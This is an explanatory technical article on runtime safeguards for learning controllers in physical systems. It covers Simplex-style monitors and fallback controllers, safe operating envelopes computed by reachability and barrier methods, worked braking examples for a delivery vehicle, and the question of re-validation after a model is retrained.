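# Runtime safeguards for learning controllers and re-validation after model changes

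## Learning controllers, safeguards and the question each update raises

A learning controller controls a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or an insulin pump, and its behaviour comes from training on data, whereas a conventional controller follows rules written by an engineer. Its developers may retrain it after the system enters service, and some controllers keep learning while they operate. Nobody can predict what a large trained model will do in every situation, so engineers often place a separate mechanism, called a runtime safeguard, between the controller and the machine. The safeguard checks the controller's commands and overrides any that would take the system out of the region where it can stay safe.

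Work on safeguards comes from control engineering, aviation and software reliability, which use different terms for much the same arrangement. Control engineers call it run time assurance or a safety filter, researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call it a shield, and researchers in automated driving call it a safety monitor or checker.

### The control loop and its three added parts

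In an ordinary control loop, sensors measure the state of the system, such as its position and speed. The controller computes a command from that state, and actuators like brakes or pumps carry out the command. The state changes, and the loop repeats.

A safeguard sits between the controller and the actuators. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a function that takes the current state and the controller's proposed command and returns the command that reaches the actuators. The safeguard must keep the system within its safety limits and, as far as that allows, should leave the proposed command unchanged.

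Most safeguards have three parts. A monitor checks whether a state or proposed command is acceptable, an intervention rule specifies what happens when it is not, and a simpler, trusted fallback controller brings the system to a safe condition or keeps it in one. Some safeguards correct the proposed command directly and need no separate fallback.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the sequence for an automated car. A trained pipeline takes in camera, lidar, radar and map data, detects other road users, predicts their movements and produces a setpoint, the target that the car's low-level controls should follow. The monitor receives the setpoint, the car's own state and the tracks of nearby objects, and returns either "allow" or "intervene". If it returns "allow", the setpoint passes through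 unchanged. If it returns "intervene", a selector can reject the setpoint or give the actuators to the fallback channel. In one line of the paper's illustrative synthetic log, the car is travelling at 14.9 metres per second (about 54 km/h), the relevant object is 23.1 metres away, and the gap is closing at 7.5 metres per second. At that rate contact is about three seconds away, and the monitor returns "intervene".

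The controller that a safeguard backs up can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which projects a recovery path and compares it with the terrain, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system uses the same manoeuvre every time, and engineers had verified it in advance.

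A monitor has to act before the system breaks a safety rule. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, so it is still in the constraint set, the states that break no safety rule at that moment. But it has already left the safe set, the states from which the system can keep within the rules indefinitely. The safe operating envelope consists of the safe set and the operating conditions under which engineers derived it.

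The safeguard also has to keep working during the faults it is meant to contain. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a neural controller and its safeguard on one chip in two isolated virtual machines, so that a crash or cyberattack on the neural side would not reach the monitor or the fallback controller. They tried the design on a pendulum and a small rover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture as separating "capability" from "authority". Developers can make the learning controller as capable as they can, but it controls the actuators only while the monitor's conditions hold.

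### Three ways a learning controller can change

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. Developers train learned AI offline, put it through safety assurance and install it in the aircraft, and the model does not change after approval.

Many developers record data in service, retrain the model on it and release an update. The FAA still classes this as learned AI because each version is fixed while in use. But every new version needs its own safety assurance, and the effort of providing it limits how often developers can release updates. This limit matters for autonomous vehicles. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) notes that manufacturers collect data from test fleets, and even from vehicles in commercial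 operation, to train the driving software further.

Learning AI changes during operation, as an insulin controller would if it adjusted its own parameters each day to the wearer's responses. An assessor has no fixed version of such a system to examine, so the FAA concludes that assurance must address the learning process itself. It treats this as a research topic and suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example to require active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

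A "model change" is any change to the learning controller's parameters, structure or training, whether it is made by an update or happens during use.

### What assessors ask for, and why retraining makes it harder to supply

People often confuse verification and validation in safety engineering. Hobbs and colleagues define verification as determining whether a system meets its requirements ("Did we build the system right?"), and validation as assessing whether it meets the needs of its users ("Did we build the right system?"). Suppose a requirement states that a car must stop for any vehicle standing in its lane. Track tests with parked vehicles would verify that it does. The car would still fail validation if the operator then found that the streets on its routes were full of cyclists, whom the requirement never mentioned.

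Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system functions as intended. The FAA similarly defines it as all the activities and documents that give sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable. Certification determines whether a system meets the criteria or standards for its class. In commercial aviation, for example, designers must show that strict safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means one in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

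For updates, re-validation means all the analysis and testing done after a model change, before anyone again accepts the system as safe for its use. This is broader than validation alone.

Conventional practice keeps this work manageable by limiting the number of changes. Terrosi and colleagues summarise the expectation that a safety-critical system should change as little as possible and that its developers should document each change clearly enough to support verification. Documentation helps because conventional designs are traceable. Aircraft requirements lead to system requirements, which lead to requirements on individual hardware and software items, and an engineer can explain each step. When someone changes a function, engineers can follow this chain to find which requirements are affected and which tests to repeat.

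According to the FAA, the lowest-level requirements of a learned system are the learned algorithm itself, for example a neural network with thousands of weights performing basic arithmetic, and no one can trace those weights to a higher requirement. Retraining changes many weights at once. The developer can record the new data and training settings, but a reviewer cannot tell from that record which manoeuvres will change. Terrosi and colleagues describe a development culture that accepts frequent changes but does not document them in a way that could directly support verification. Zheng and colleagues conclude that certification based on a snapshot taken before deployment suits such systems poorly.

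### Operational profile, probability of failure on demand and coverage

If a design cannot be explained step by step, its safety argument must rely more on measured performance, mainly on three quantities.

The first two concern demands, the occasions on which a system or safeguard must act correctly. The operational profile describes how often each kind of demand occurs in actual use. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from that profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes these definitions from traditional software reliability and gives a formula for a simple case, in which the system always responds to the same demand in the same way and the tester can recognise every failure:

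pfd = sum, over all demands on which the system fails, of the probability of that demand

Suppose a braking monitor fails only when a cyclist emerges from behind a parked van. For a delivery fleet in a city centre, that situation might make up 2 in every 100 demands, giving a pfd of 0.02. For a fleet that keeps to motorways, it might make up 1 in 10,000, giving a pfd of 0.0001. The failure probability differs by a factor of 200 for identical software, so a pfd has to come with a statement of the use it applies to. Zhao adds that a change in software, hardware, configuration or environment can invalidate a pfd claim.

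In practice, assessors estimate these probabilities from records. Salako and Muhammad treat each monitor decision as one demand and give an example of 50,000 decisions under one set of driving conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. The observed failure rate is 4 in 50,000, or 0.00008 per decision. This rate counts both kinds of error equally, although a missed intervention may kill the passengers and a needless one may only annoy them. Successive decisions also resemble each other, so 50,000 of them can provide much less information than 50,000 unrelated ones.

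A record without failures can also mislead. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) starts from the standard model, in which a system with failure probability x has a probability of (1 − x)<sup>n</sup> of handling n independent demands without failing. By this formula, a system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has about a 37 per cent chance of handling 1,000 in a row correctly.

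Coverage, the third quantity, applies to the safeguard. It is the share of accidents the controller would otherwise cause that the safeguard prevents. Terrosi and colleagues compute it in simulation as the number of crashes the safeguard averts divided by the number the controller would have had alone. If a controller on its own would crash 20 times in a million kilometres and the safeguard prevents 18 of those crashes, coverage is 0.9 and two crashes remain. In general:

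accident rate with safeguard = (1 − coverage) × accident rate without safeguard

The formula leaves out accidents that the safeguard causes, such as a rear-end collision after it brakes hard for no reason. Coverage is also hard to measure on the road because the denominator counts events that did not happen. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking does not necessarily show that braking was needed. Measuring coverage requires reconstructing what the car would have done without the intervention, and the answer depends on the model used.

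### Simplex and the question of re-validation

The Simplex architecture, the best-known safeguard design, began as a way of changing controllers. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it in the 1990s, and Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They were concerned that factories and defence systems were stuck with outdated software because nobody dared to change it. In one of their anecdotes, a research department improved the yield and quality of a manufacturing process on a pilot plant, but the line manager would not install the improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

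Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote did not solve the problem, because of what Sha and colleagues called the "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the whole system fails.

Simplex lets a new controller differ from the old one as long as the system stays within stated limits, and keeps a trusted controller ready to take over. To change controllers while the plant is running, the system first feeds live data to the new software and monitors its commands without using them. Once those commands have settled, the system turns the old software off and the new software on. Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex with a computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction. They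 invited members of the audience to rewrite the control software as it ran and insert any bug they liked. By the developers' account, the audience could improve the control but not degrade it. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same approach to a vapour deposition process used in making semiconductors. Engineers later adopted Simplex for controllers built on deep learning, which are updated far more often than factory controllers were in the 1990s.

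Anyone who builds or approves a learning controller with a runtime safeguard has to decide whether engineers must still re-validate the controller after each model change if the safeguard is trusted.

Hobbs and colleagues argue that the safety verification "does not need to be repeated" when the controller changes, because the safeguard does not depend on the controller's inner structure. They still want some level of confidence in the controller itself. Zheng and colleagues say that an updated component may need only local checks if it still meets the conditions that the rest of the system relies on. Terrosi and colleagues disagree for any safety argument that uses measured coverage. They argue that every change to the controller invalidates the coverage estimate, because coverage depends on which hazards the controller produces.

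## Defining the safe operating envelope

Before a safeguard can check anything, engineers have to turn each safety rule into a condition on numbers that the machine can measure. They first choose the state, a list of quantities such as position and speed that describes the system well enough to predict its motion under given commands. Each rule then becomes a function φ of the state x, which is negative when the state breaks the rule and zero or positive otherwise. The constraint set contains every state that passes all the rules:

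constraint set = { x : φ<sub>i</sub>(x) ≥ 0 for every rule i }

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other, where φ is the distance between them minus 30. For a car, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) uses three inequalities to set minimum values for the distance to other objects, the time to collision and the margin to the edge of the road.

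A simpler case is a delivery vehicle driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a parked lorry, with no room to steer around it. The state consists of the gap d and the speed v. The vehicle must not hit the lorry, so φ is d.

### Why obeying the rule now is not enough

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, is 8 metres from the lorry, and can slow by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping takes two seconds at an average speed of 5 metres per second, so the vehicle needs 10 metres. It obeys the rule, since d is 8, but it will hit the lorry at about 4.5 metres per second even if it brakes fully at once.

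Roboticists call such states inevitable collision states. According to Derajić's *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), these states extend from a fixed obstacle towards the robot by roughly the robot's braking distance. For a moving obstacle, they also depend on the relative motion, so a robot can be in one while still a considerable distance away.

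Control theory excludes these states with the idea of invariance. A set S is forward invariant under a particular controller if a system that starts in S never leaves it:

if x(t<sub>0</sub>) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ t<sub>0</sub>

A set S can be forward invariant under a controller that brakes but not under one that holds its speed. S is control invariant if at least one controller can make it forward invariant within the actuator limits. The largest control invariant set inside the constraint set is called the viability kernel. If the system starts outside the kernel, no controller can keep it inside the constraint set forever.

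The viability kernel is therefore the largest possible safe set. Engineers can rarely compute it exactly, so they usually use a smaller control invariant set inside it as the safe set. Leaving out some safe states makes the safeguard intervene earlier than it has to, but the guarantee fails if the set includes even a few states from outside the kernel.

For the delivery vehicle, with perfect sensors and brakes that act instantly, the kernel has a simple formula, in which b is the braking rate:

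d ≥ v²/(2b)

Engineers can check that full braking keeps the vehicle inside this set without following every possible motion. The set is h ≥ 0, where h = d − v²/(2b). By Nagumo's theorem, for sufficiently smooth systems, the set is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point on the edge, where h = 0. Under full braking, the gap d and the braking distance v²/(2b) both shrink at v metres per second. A vehicle that starts on the edge therefore stays at h = 0 and comes to rest just as the gap closes.

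### The braking condition for the delivery vehicle

A real vehicle also needs room for reaction time and for measurement error. Let τ be the delay between taking a measurement and the brakes taking effect, and let e be the largest error in the measured gap. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and an error of up to 0.5 metres, the vehicle needs three distances:

- During the delay it travels vτ = 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres at constant speed.
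- Braking takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives v²/(2b) = 100/10 = 10 metres.
- The true gap may be 0.5 metres shorter than the measured one.

The total is 12.5 metres, and the general condition on the measured gap is:

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b) + e

On a wet road, the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 2.5 metres per second squared. The braking distance then doubles to 20 metres, and the vehicle needs 22.5 metres to stop. With a gap of 12.5 metres, it could drive no faster than about 7.3 metres per second (26 km/h).

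This condition assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during the delay. Work on automated driving usually assumes something worse. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced an approach called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which pairs a minimum distance with a required response when the distance becomes too short. As *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, the rear vehicle may do anything during its response time, so the calculation has to use the worst case, which is acceleration at the maximum rate a. For a fixed obstacle, and with the sensor error added, this gives:

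d ≥ vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b) + e

If the delivery vehicle can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 13.4 metres on a dry road. This condition holds for any controller because it depends only on the motor's limits. The 12.5-metre condition assumes that the learning controller does not speed up during the delay, which a retrained version might do.

### Finding safe sets for harder systems

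The delivery vehicle has two state variables and one obvious manoeuvre. A quadcopter model that includes orientation and turning rates has about a dozen variables, and nobody can write down its safe set by inspection. Engineers use four main methods to find safe sets for such systems.

A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy. It is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every motion under a given controller. Since it cannot rise, the system can never leave a region in which the function is below some fixed value. Hobbs and colleagues apply this to a mass on a damped spring whose position x<sub>1</sub> and speed x<sub>2</sub> must both stay between −1 and 1. Their function is:

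V = 1.2x<sub>1</sub>² + 0.2x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + 1.1x<sub>2</sub>²

The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse inside the permitted square, so the ellipse is a safe set. It covers about 69 per cent of the square, and some of the states it leaves out are also safe. The method requires a controller that brings the system to rest at a known point. Engineers obtain V for linear systems by solving a matrix equation, but there is no general method for finding it for nonlinear systems. An ellipse also often fits an irregularly shaped safe set poorly.

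A barrier certificate is a function like h above, together with a proof that the system cannot cross the edge where h = 0. The system does not have to settle. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, describe the general search for a certificate as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. If polynomials describe the system's motion, a solver can look for a certificate in the form of a sum of squares, which can never be negative. Hobbs and colleagues rate the amount of computation this takes as moderate to high. Adhikary and Dey instead approximate the system as linear around an operating point and use quadratic functions, which makes the optimisation much easier. Their guarantee then depends on how good the linear approximation is.

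Hamilton–Jacobi reachability comes closest to computing the viability kernel itself. It works backwards from failure to find the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which failure may be unavoidable within a time T:

tube(T) = { x : for every control signal, some disturbance brings the system to failure within time T }

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes the calculation as a game between the control input and a disturbance, such as wind, that pushes the system towards failure. If the failure states are fixed, the set of states outside the tube approaches the viability kernel as T grows. The method needs a model of the system's motion, the actuator limits, the failure states and a bound on the disturbance. It can handle nonlinear systems and safe sets of any shape.

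The standard form of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability divides the state space into a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 51 points per variable has about 133,000 cells for three variables, 6.8 million for four and 345 million for five. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a three-variable problem of this size in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, fast enough to repeat the calculation while a robot is moving. A four-variable problem took 0.22 seconds, or 16 milliseconds on a coarser grid of 31 points per variable. They acknowledge that their program does not change the exponential growth. Derajić puts the practical limit of grid methods at five or six variables.

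Neural networks can handle systems with more variables by learning an approximation of the solution. Derajić trained them for systems with up to 13 variables, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80. But a small error near the edge of the safe set can label an unsafe state as safe, and a low error on test states does not guarantee accuracy at the states between them. Derajić designed the network to learn only a non-negative amount to subtract from the measured distance to an obstacle. The learned safe set therefore cannot include the obstacle itself, but it can still include states from which a collision is inevitable.

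The fourth method simulates a known fallback manoeuvre from the current state at each moment, instead of computing the whole safe set. The safeguard accepts the state if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a backup set, a small set of states already known to be safe. A stopped ground vehicle is in such a set. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circular holding pattern for an aeroplane that cannot stop in the air, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The F-16 ground collision avoidance system works this way, with a roll and pull-up as its manoeuvre.

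One simulation is still practical to run for systems with many variables, and engineers can add a new obstacle without recomputing a set. But because the method considers only one manoeuvre, it rejects states from which another would have worked, such as steering around the lorry. The simulation usually checks only a series of points along the path, so it can miss a brief violation between two points unless the engineers add a margin. Its prediction also becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

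### Disturbances, model error and the cost of margins

Each of these methods gives a guarantee about a model of the system. To bring the guarantee closer to the real system, engineers can add a term for everything the model leaves out, such as wind or friction, and assume a bound on the size of that term. They then look for a robustly forward invariant set, which the system, once inside, never leaves as long as the disturbance stays within the bound. In the fallback method, the safeguard then has to compute a region that contains every path the disturbance could produce, instead of simulating a single path.

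The guarantee holds only if the bound is correct. If the delivery vehicle keeps using its 12.5-metre condition on a wet road, it brakes too late and can hit the lorry at about 7 metres per second.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of model error on a parcel-delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path on a sidewalk. They computed a safe set for each fallback controller by dividing the robot's possible positions and headings into small boxes and following each box forward in time, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. Their monitor predicted the robot's state a short time ahead and switched to the fallback controller if that state lay outside the safe set. They tested the monitor by reversing the main controller's steering commands.

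When the simulation used the same equations as the safe set, predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within 1 metre of its path in all 4,000 runs. A more realistic simulator added wheel slip and sensor noise. With the same prediction time, the simulated robot strayed up to 3.3 metres from its path, and the physical robot strayed up to 11.4 metres. Predicting ten periods ahead worked in the simulator, but the physical robot still broke the 1-metre limit three times. It stayed within the limit only when predicting fifteen periods (0.75 seconds) ahead, straying at most 0.7 metres over 70 interventions on circular tracks.

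The margin that made the robot safe thus came from trials, and the proof covered only the simplified equations. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip and actuator delay to the offline calculation so that a proof could replace the trial and error. Until someone does that, the evidence for the fifteen-period margin is empirical, like the evidence for a measured accident rate, and a change of tyres or payload could make the margin too small.

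Very wide margins shrink the safe set, so the safeguard takes over often and leaves much of the learning controller's ability unused. Derajić describes an extreme case, the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot in a dense crowd assumes worst-case behavior from everyone around it and finds no permissible way forward.

A less restrictive option is to let the envelope depend on the situation. Jäger and colleagues computed separate safe sets for different ranges of path curvature, and at run time the monitor used only those that applied to the path ahead. This gave the main controller more room, but it made safety depend on the curvature estimate. Averaging over a long stretch of path smoothed out noise but could underestimate sharp bends, while averaging over a short stretch caused needless interventions.

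Weekly and Bayen propose recomputing the set continuously from current estimates of friction, road shape and the behaviour of other vehicles, because changes in these conditions make a set computed before the journey out of date. They have shown that the calculation is fast enough for small models. They say the most direct test of the idea would be to compare this safeguard with one that uses a precomputed set while conditions change, but they have not yet done this.

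### Other road users and missing rules

Some hazards cannot be modelled as a bounded disturbance. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other vehicles, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* uses this example to show that absolute safety is impossible in traffic, and adds that forbidding such situations would mean "staying in the parking lot". In invariance terms, if other drivers may do anything, the viability kernel contains almost no state in which a car is on the road.

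Responsibility-Sensitive Safety limits what the calculation assumes about other road users, using limits modelled on the legal duty to take reasonable care. For a car following another, the method assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than a stated maximum. The proof follows the pattern of forward invariance. The rear car begins with a safe gap. As soon as the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula for the gap ensures that the cars do not collide during this time.

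The required gap depends heavily on the assumed maximum braking of the car in front. If that car is also driving at 10 metres per second and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it will travel at least another 6.25 metres before it stops, so the required gap falls from 12.5 metres to 6.25. If the car instead hits something and stops dead, the delivery vehicle will need 6.25 metres more than this gap to stop.

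IEEE, the engineering standards body, sets a minimum list of such assumptions and foreseeable scenarios for automated driving in its standard 2846, amended in 2025. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) covers how to choose values for a given scenario, update them as it unfolds and validate the choice. These documents make the assumptions explicit and open to challenge, but other road users may still not behave as assumed.

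Intentions are harder still, because no sensor measures them. A pedestrian standing at the kerb may be waiting for a friend or about to cross. If the delivery vehicle always allows for a sudden step into the road, it must slow to about 5.8 metres per second (21 km/h) by the time it is 5 metres away. If it relies on a prediction that the pedestrian will wait, it can keep its speed, but its safe set will be wrong if the prediction is wrong. Derajić also contrasts predicting an obstacle's motion with planning for the worst motion within a bound. The choice depends on how much delay the operator will accept to protect against a misjudged intention, which reachability analysis cannot determine.

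An envelope also cannot protect against a hazard that its rules don't cover. Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as a route through a restricted zone or one that skipped a required checkpoint. Monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, since the car was not about to hit anything. When the monitor also tracked checkpoints, restricted zones and the remaining fuel budget, the share of successful missions rose from about 0.44 to 0.73. These hazards were easy to express as inequalities once the state included the right quantities.

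### Operating conditions

Besides the safe set, the envelope has to state its operating conditions. For the delivery vehicle's 12.5 metres at 10 metres per second, the main ones are these:

| Condition | Assumed value | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rate | At least 5 m/s² | Rain, ice, worn brakes, a heavy load or a downhill slope |
| Delay before braking | At most 0.2 s, at constant speed | A slower computer or brake, or a controller that accelerates during the delay |
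| Error in the measured gap | At most 0.5 m | Fog, dirt or a misaligned sensor |
| Detection distance | At least 12.5 m | Blind bends, or objects too low for the sensor |
| Obstacle | Fixed | Pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming traffic |

The conditions have to hold until the vehicle has finished its recovery, but they can change on the way. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres from the lorry, is safe on a dry road, but if the road ahead is wet it is already too close, because it would need 22.5 metres. Jäger and colleagues deal with the same problem by requiring the curvature range to cover the longest time a fallback controller may need to recover. The delivery vehicle should therefore use the wet-road braking rate as soon as any part of the road it might need for stopping could be wet.

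## Choosing how the safeguard intervenes

Once engineers have defined an envelope, they must decide what the safeguard does with a command that would take the system outside it. A switching design discards the command and gives a fallback controller control of the actuators. A filtering design changes the command as little as possible and passes on the corrected version.

Suppose the delivery vehicle is driving at 10 metres per second on a dry road, 13.5 metres from the parked lorry. At that speed it needs a measured gap of 12.5 metres. Its learning controller proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for the next 0.1 seconds. The vehicle would then be travelling at 10.2 metres per second with 12.49 metres left, but it would need 12.94 metres.

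A switching design brakes fully, at 5 metres per second squared. A filter reduces the proposed acceleration to 0, so the vehicle covers one metre at constant speed and ends the step with exactly the required gap of 12.5 metres. This calculation assumes that commands take effect immediately, and the required gap includes the 0.2-second delay as a reserve.

### Switching to a fallback controller

Classic Simplex repeats a short routine at every control step, which Hobbs and colleagues set out as an algorithm:

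1. Take the current state and the proposed command.
2. Use a model of the system to calculate the state one step later.
3. If that state lies in a set that the fallback controller can keep the system in, pass the command to the actuators.
4. Otherwise, send the fallback controller's command.

The safety proof is short. The system starts inside the set, every accepted command leaves it inside, and the fallback controller keeps it inside by definition. The proof does not involve the learning controller, so it still holds after retraining if the model and the fallback controller stay the same.

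The routine has to check the proposed command as well as the current state. At 13.5 metres the delivery vehicle still meets its condition, so a monitor that checked only the current gap and speed would allow the acceleration. One step later the vehicle would be 0.45 metres short of the gap it needs, a shortfall nearly as large as the whole allowance for sensor error.

Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out of their pendulum safeguard because computing time was tight and their estimate of the recoverable region was already very cautious. They saw no failures from the omission in their experiments, but they say guaranteed stability requires the prediction.

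### Handing control back

In early Simplex designs, an unsafe command disabled the new controller until someone re-enabled it by hand, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. This suits a factory with an engineer nearby, but a delivery robot would be stranded the first time the safeguard intervened.

An automatic safeguard can be unlatched, returning control as soon as its danger condition clears, or latched, keeping control until a separate release condition is met. The F-16 ground collision system, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

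Unlatched switching can make control oscillate. If the delivery vehicle's controller keeps proposing an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the safeguard brakes fully for three steps, allows one step of acceleration, and then brakes again, all within half a second. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators, interrupt on-board equipment and make passengers uncomfortable.

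The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. Nesti and colleagues defined an instability index for their pendulum that is 0 at the upright position and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and gives control back only when the index falls below 0.1.

Phan and colleagues used distance to obstacles to decide when a small simulated rover should switch controllers. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within about 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

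Under a second rule, the safeguard simulates the learning controller for several steps and returns control if no new intervention would follow. Either rule is safe because the ordinary check resumes as soon as the learning controller regains control. But the simulation has to use the current version of the controller. If it uses an old version after an update, the safeguard may return control just before it has to intervene again.

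### Retraining after an intervention: Neural Simplex

Ordinary Simplex does not correct the learning controller after an intervention, so the controller may repeat the mistake that caused it. Neural Simplex, which Phan and colleagues introduced, retrains the learning controller while the fallback is in control.

During this time the neural controller runs in shadow mode. It keeps computing commands, but they do not reach the actuators. A simulator calculates where each command would have taken the system, and a reinforcement learning algorithm scores the result. For the rover, a command that would have triggered the safeguard scored −20,000, and one that would have reached the target scored 10,000. Every other command lost points in proportion to the remaining distance.

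Phan and colleagues ran the simulated rover from 10,000 random starting points in a field of 12 obstacles. The safeguard intervened in 456 runs, and the fallback controller was in charge for about 71,000 steps, with one update to the network at each step. They then tested the network without the safeguard, before and after retraining, from the same 1,000 starting points:

| | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
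|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a command that would trigger the safeguard | 100 | 79 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |
| Runs that timed out | 35 | 49 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training. Phan and colleagues argue that retraining during use concentrates on situations the system meets. But the obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, so the figures apply only to that obstacle field. The improvement was also uneven, since more runs timed out after 20,000 updates than before retraining.

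In a second simulation, Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained a controller for an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. The safeguard intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

The safety guarantee holds throughout retraining because it depends only on the check and the fallback controller. It does not cover the network's performance, which can get worse from one update to the next.

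### Checking the fallback at run time: Black-Box Simplex

Classic and Neural Simplex both need a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. There is no direct way to construct one for nonlinear systems. Several designs reduce this work by checking a specific recovery plan while the system runs.

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) lets the main controller leave the region where the backup controller is proved safe, as long as it can show a way back. At each step, the main controller proposes a series of future commands. The safeguard simulates them, and if they lead back to the proved region, it applies the first command and stores the rest. If the main controller later fails to propose a valid series, the safeguard applies the stored commands and then leaves the backup controller in charge permanently. A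 smaller proved region takes less work beforehand but requires a longer series of commands at run time.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for a proved fallback controller altogether. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machines.) Their design works as follows:

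1. The learning controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller, which may be another neural network, builds a plan that starts with this command and continues with a recovery.
3. The safeguard checks that the plan is permanently safe: it must break no rule, even if the system repeats the last command forever.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
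5. The actuators receive the next command from the stored plan.

The delivery vehicle's new plan would be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. The safeguard rejects this plan because it leaves too little room, and carries out the next command of the previous plan, which is to brake.

Mehmood and colleagues proved that the system stays safe whatever either controller outputs, as long as the first stored plan is permanently safe and the safeguard never accepts an unsafe plan. They also proved a transparency result: the safeguard never overrides the learning controller if each of the learning controller's commands leaves some safe plan available, the fallback controller always finds such a plan, and the safeguard accepts it. Retraining the learning controller does not affect the safety result but can break the first condition for transparency.

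In a test of the design, 12 simulated robots had to cross to the opposite side of a circle. The safeguard rejected new plans 10 times, and all the robots arrived. The smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed, 1.7.

The other test used simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback controller was a set of collision-avoidance neural networks, adapted from a system designed for pairs of aircraft. The required minimum separation was 1,500 feet. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, much farther than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, so each could stay closer to its direct route. With 15 aircraft,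 it kept the closest pair 1,500.5 feet apart.

A margin of half a foot is enough in these tests because the safeguard's model and the simulated aircraft are identical. Real aircraft would need a wider margin.

Computing time is another obstacle. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, a single processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each of 15 aircraft in the two seconds between decisions, but the aircraft needed nearly a minute to reach the centre from the edge of the circle. A version for real flight would need faster code or many processors.

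### Several fallback controllers

A single fallback controller can recover the system only from certain states. Adding others with different strengths gives the learning controller more room.

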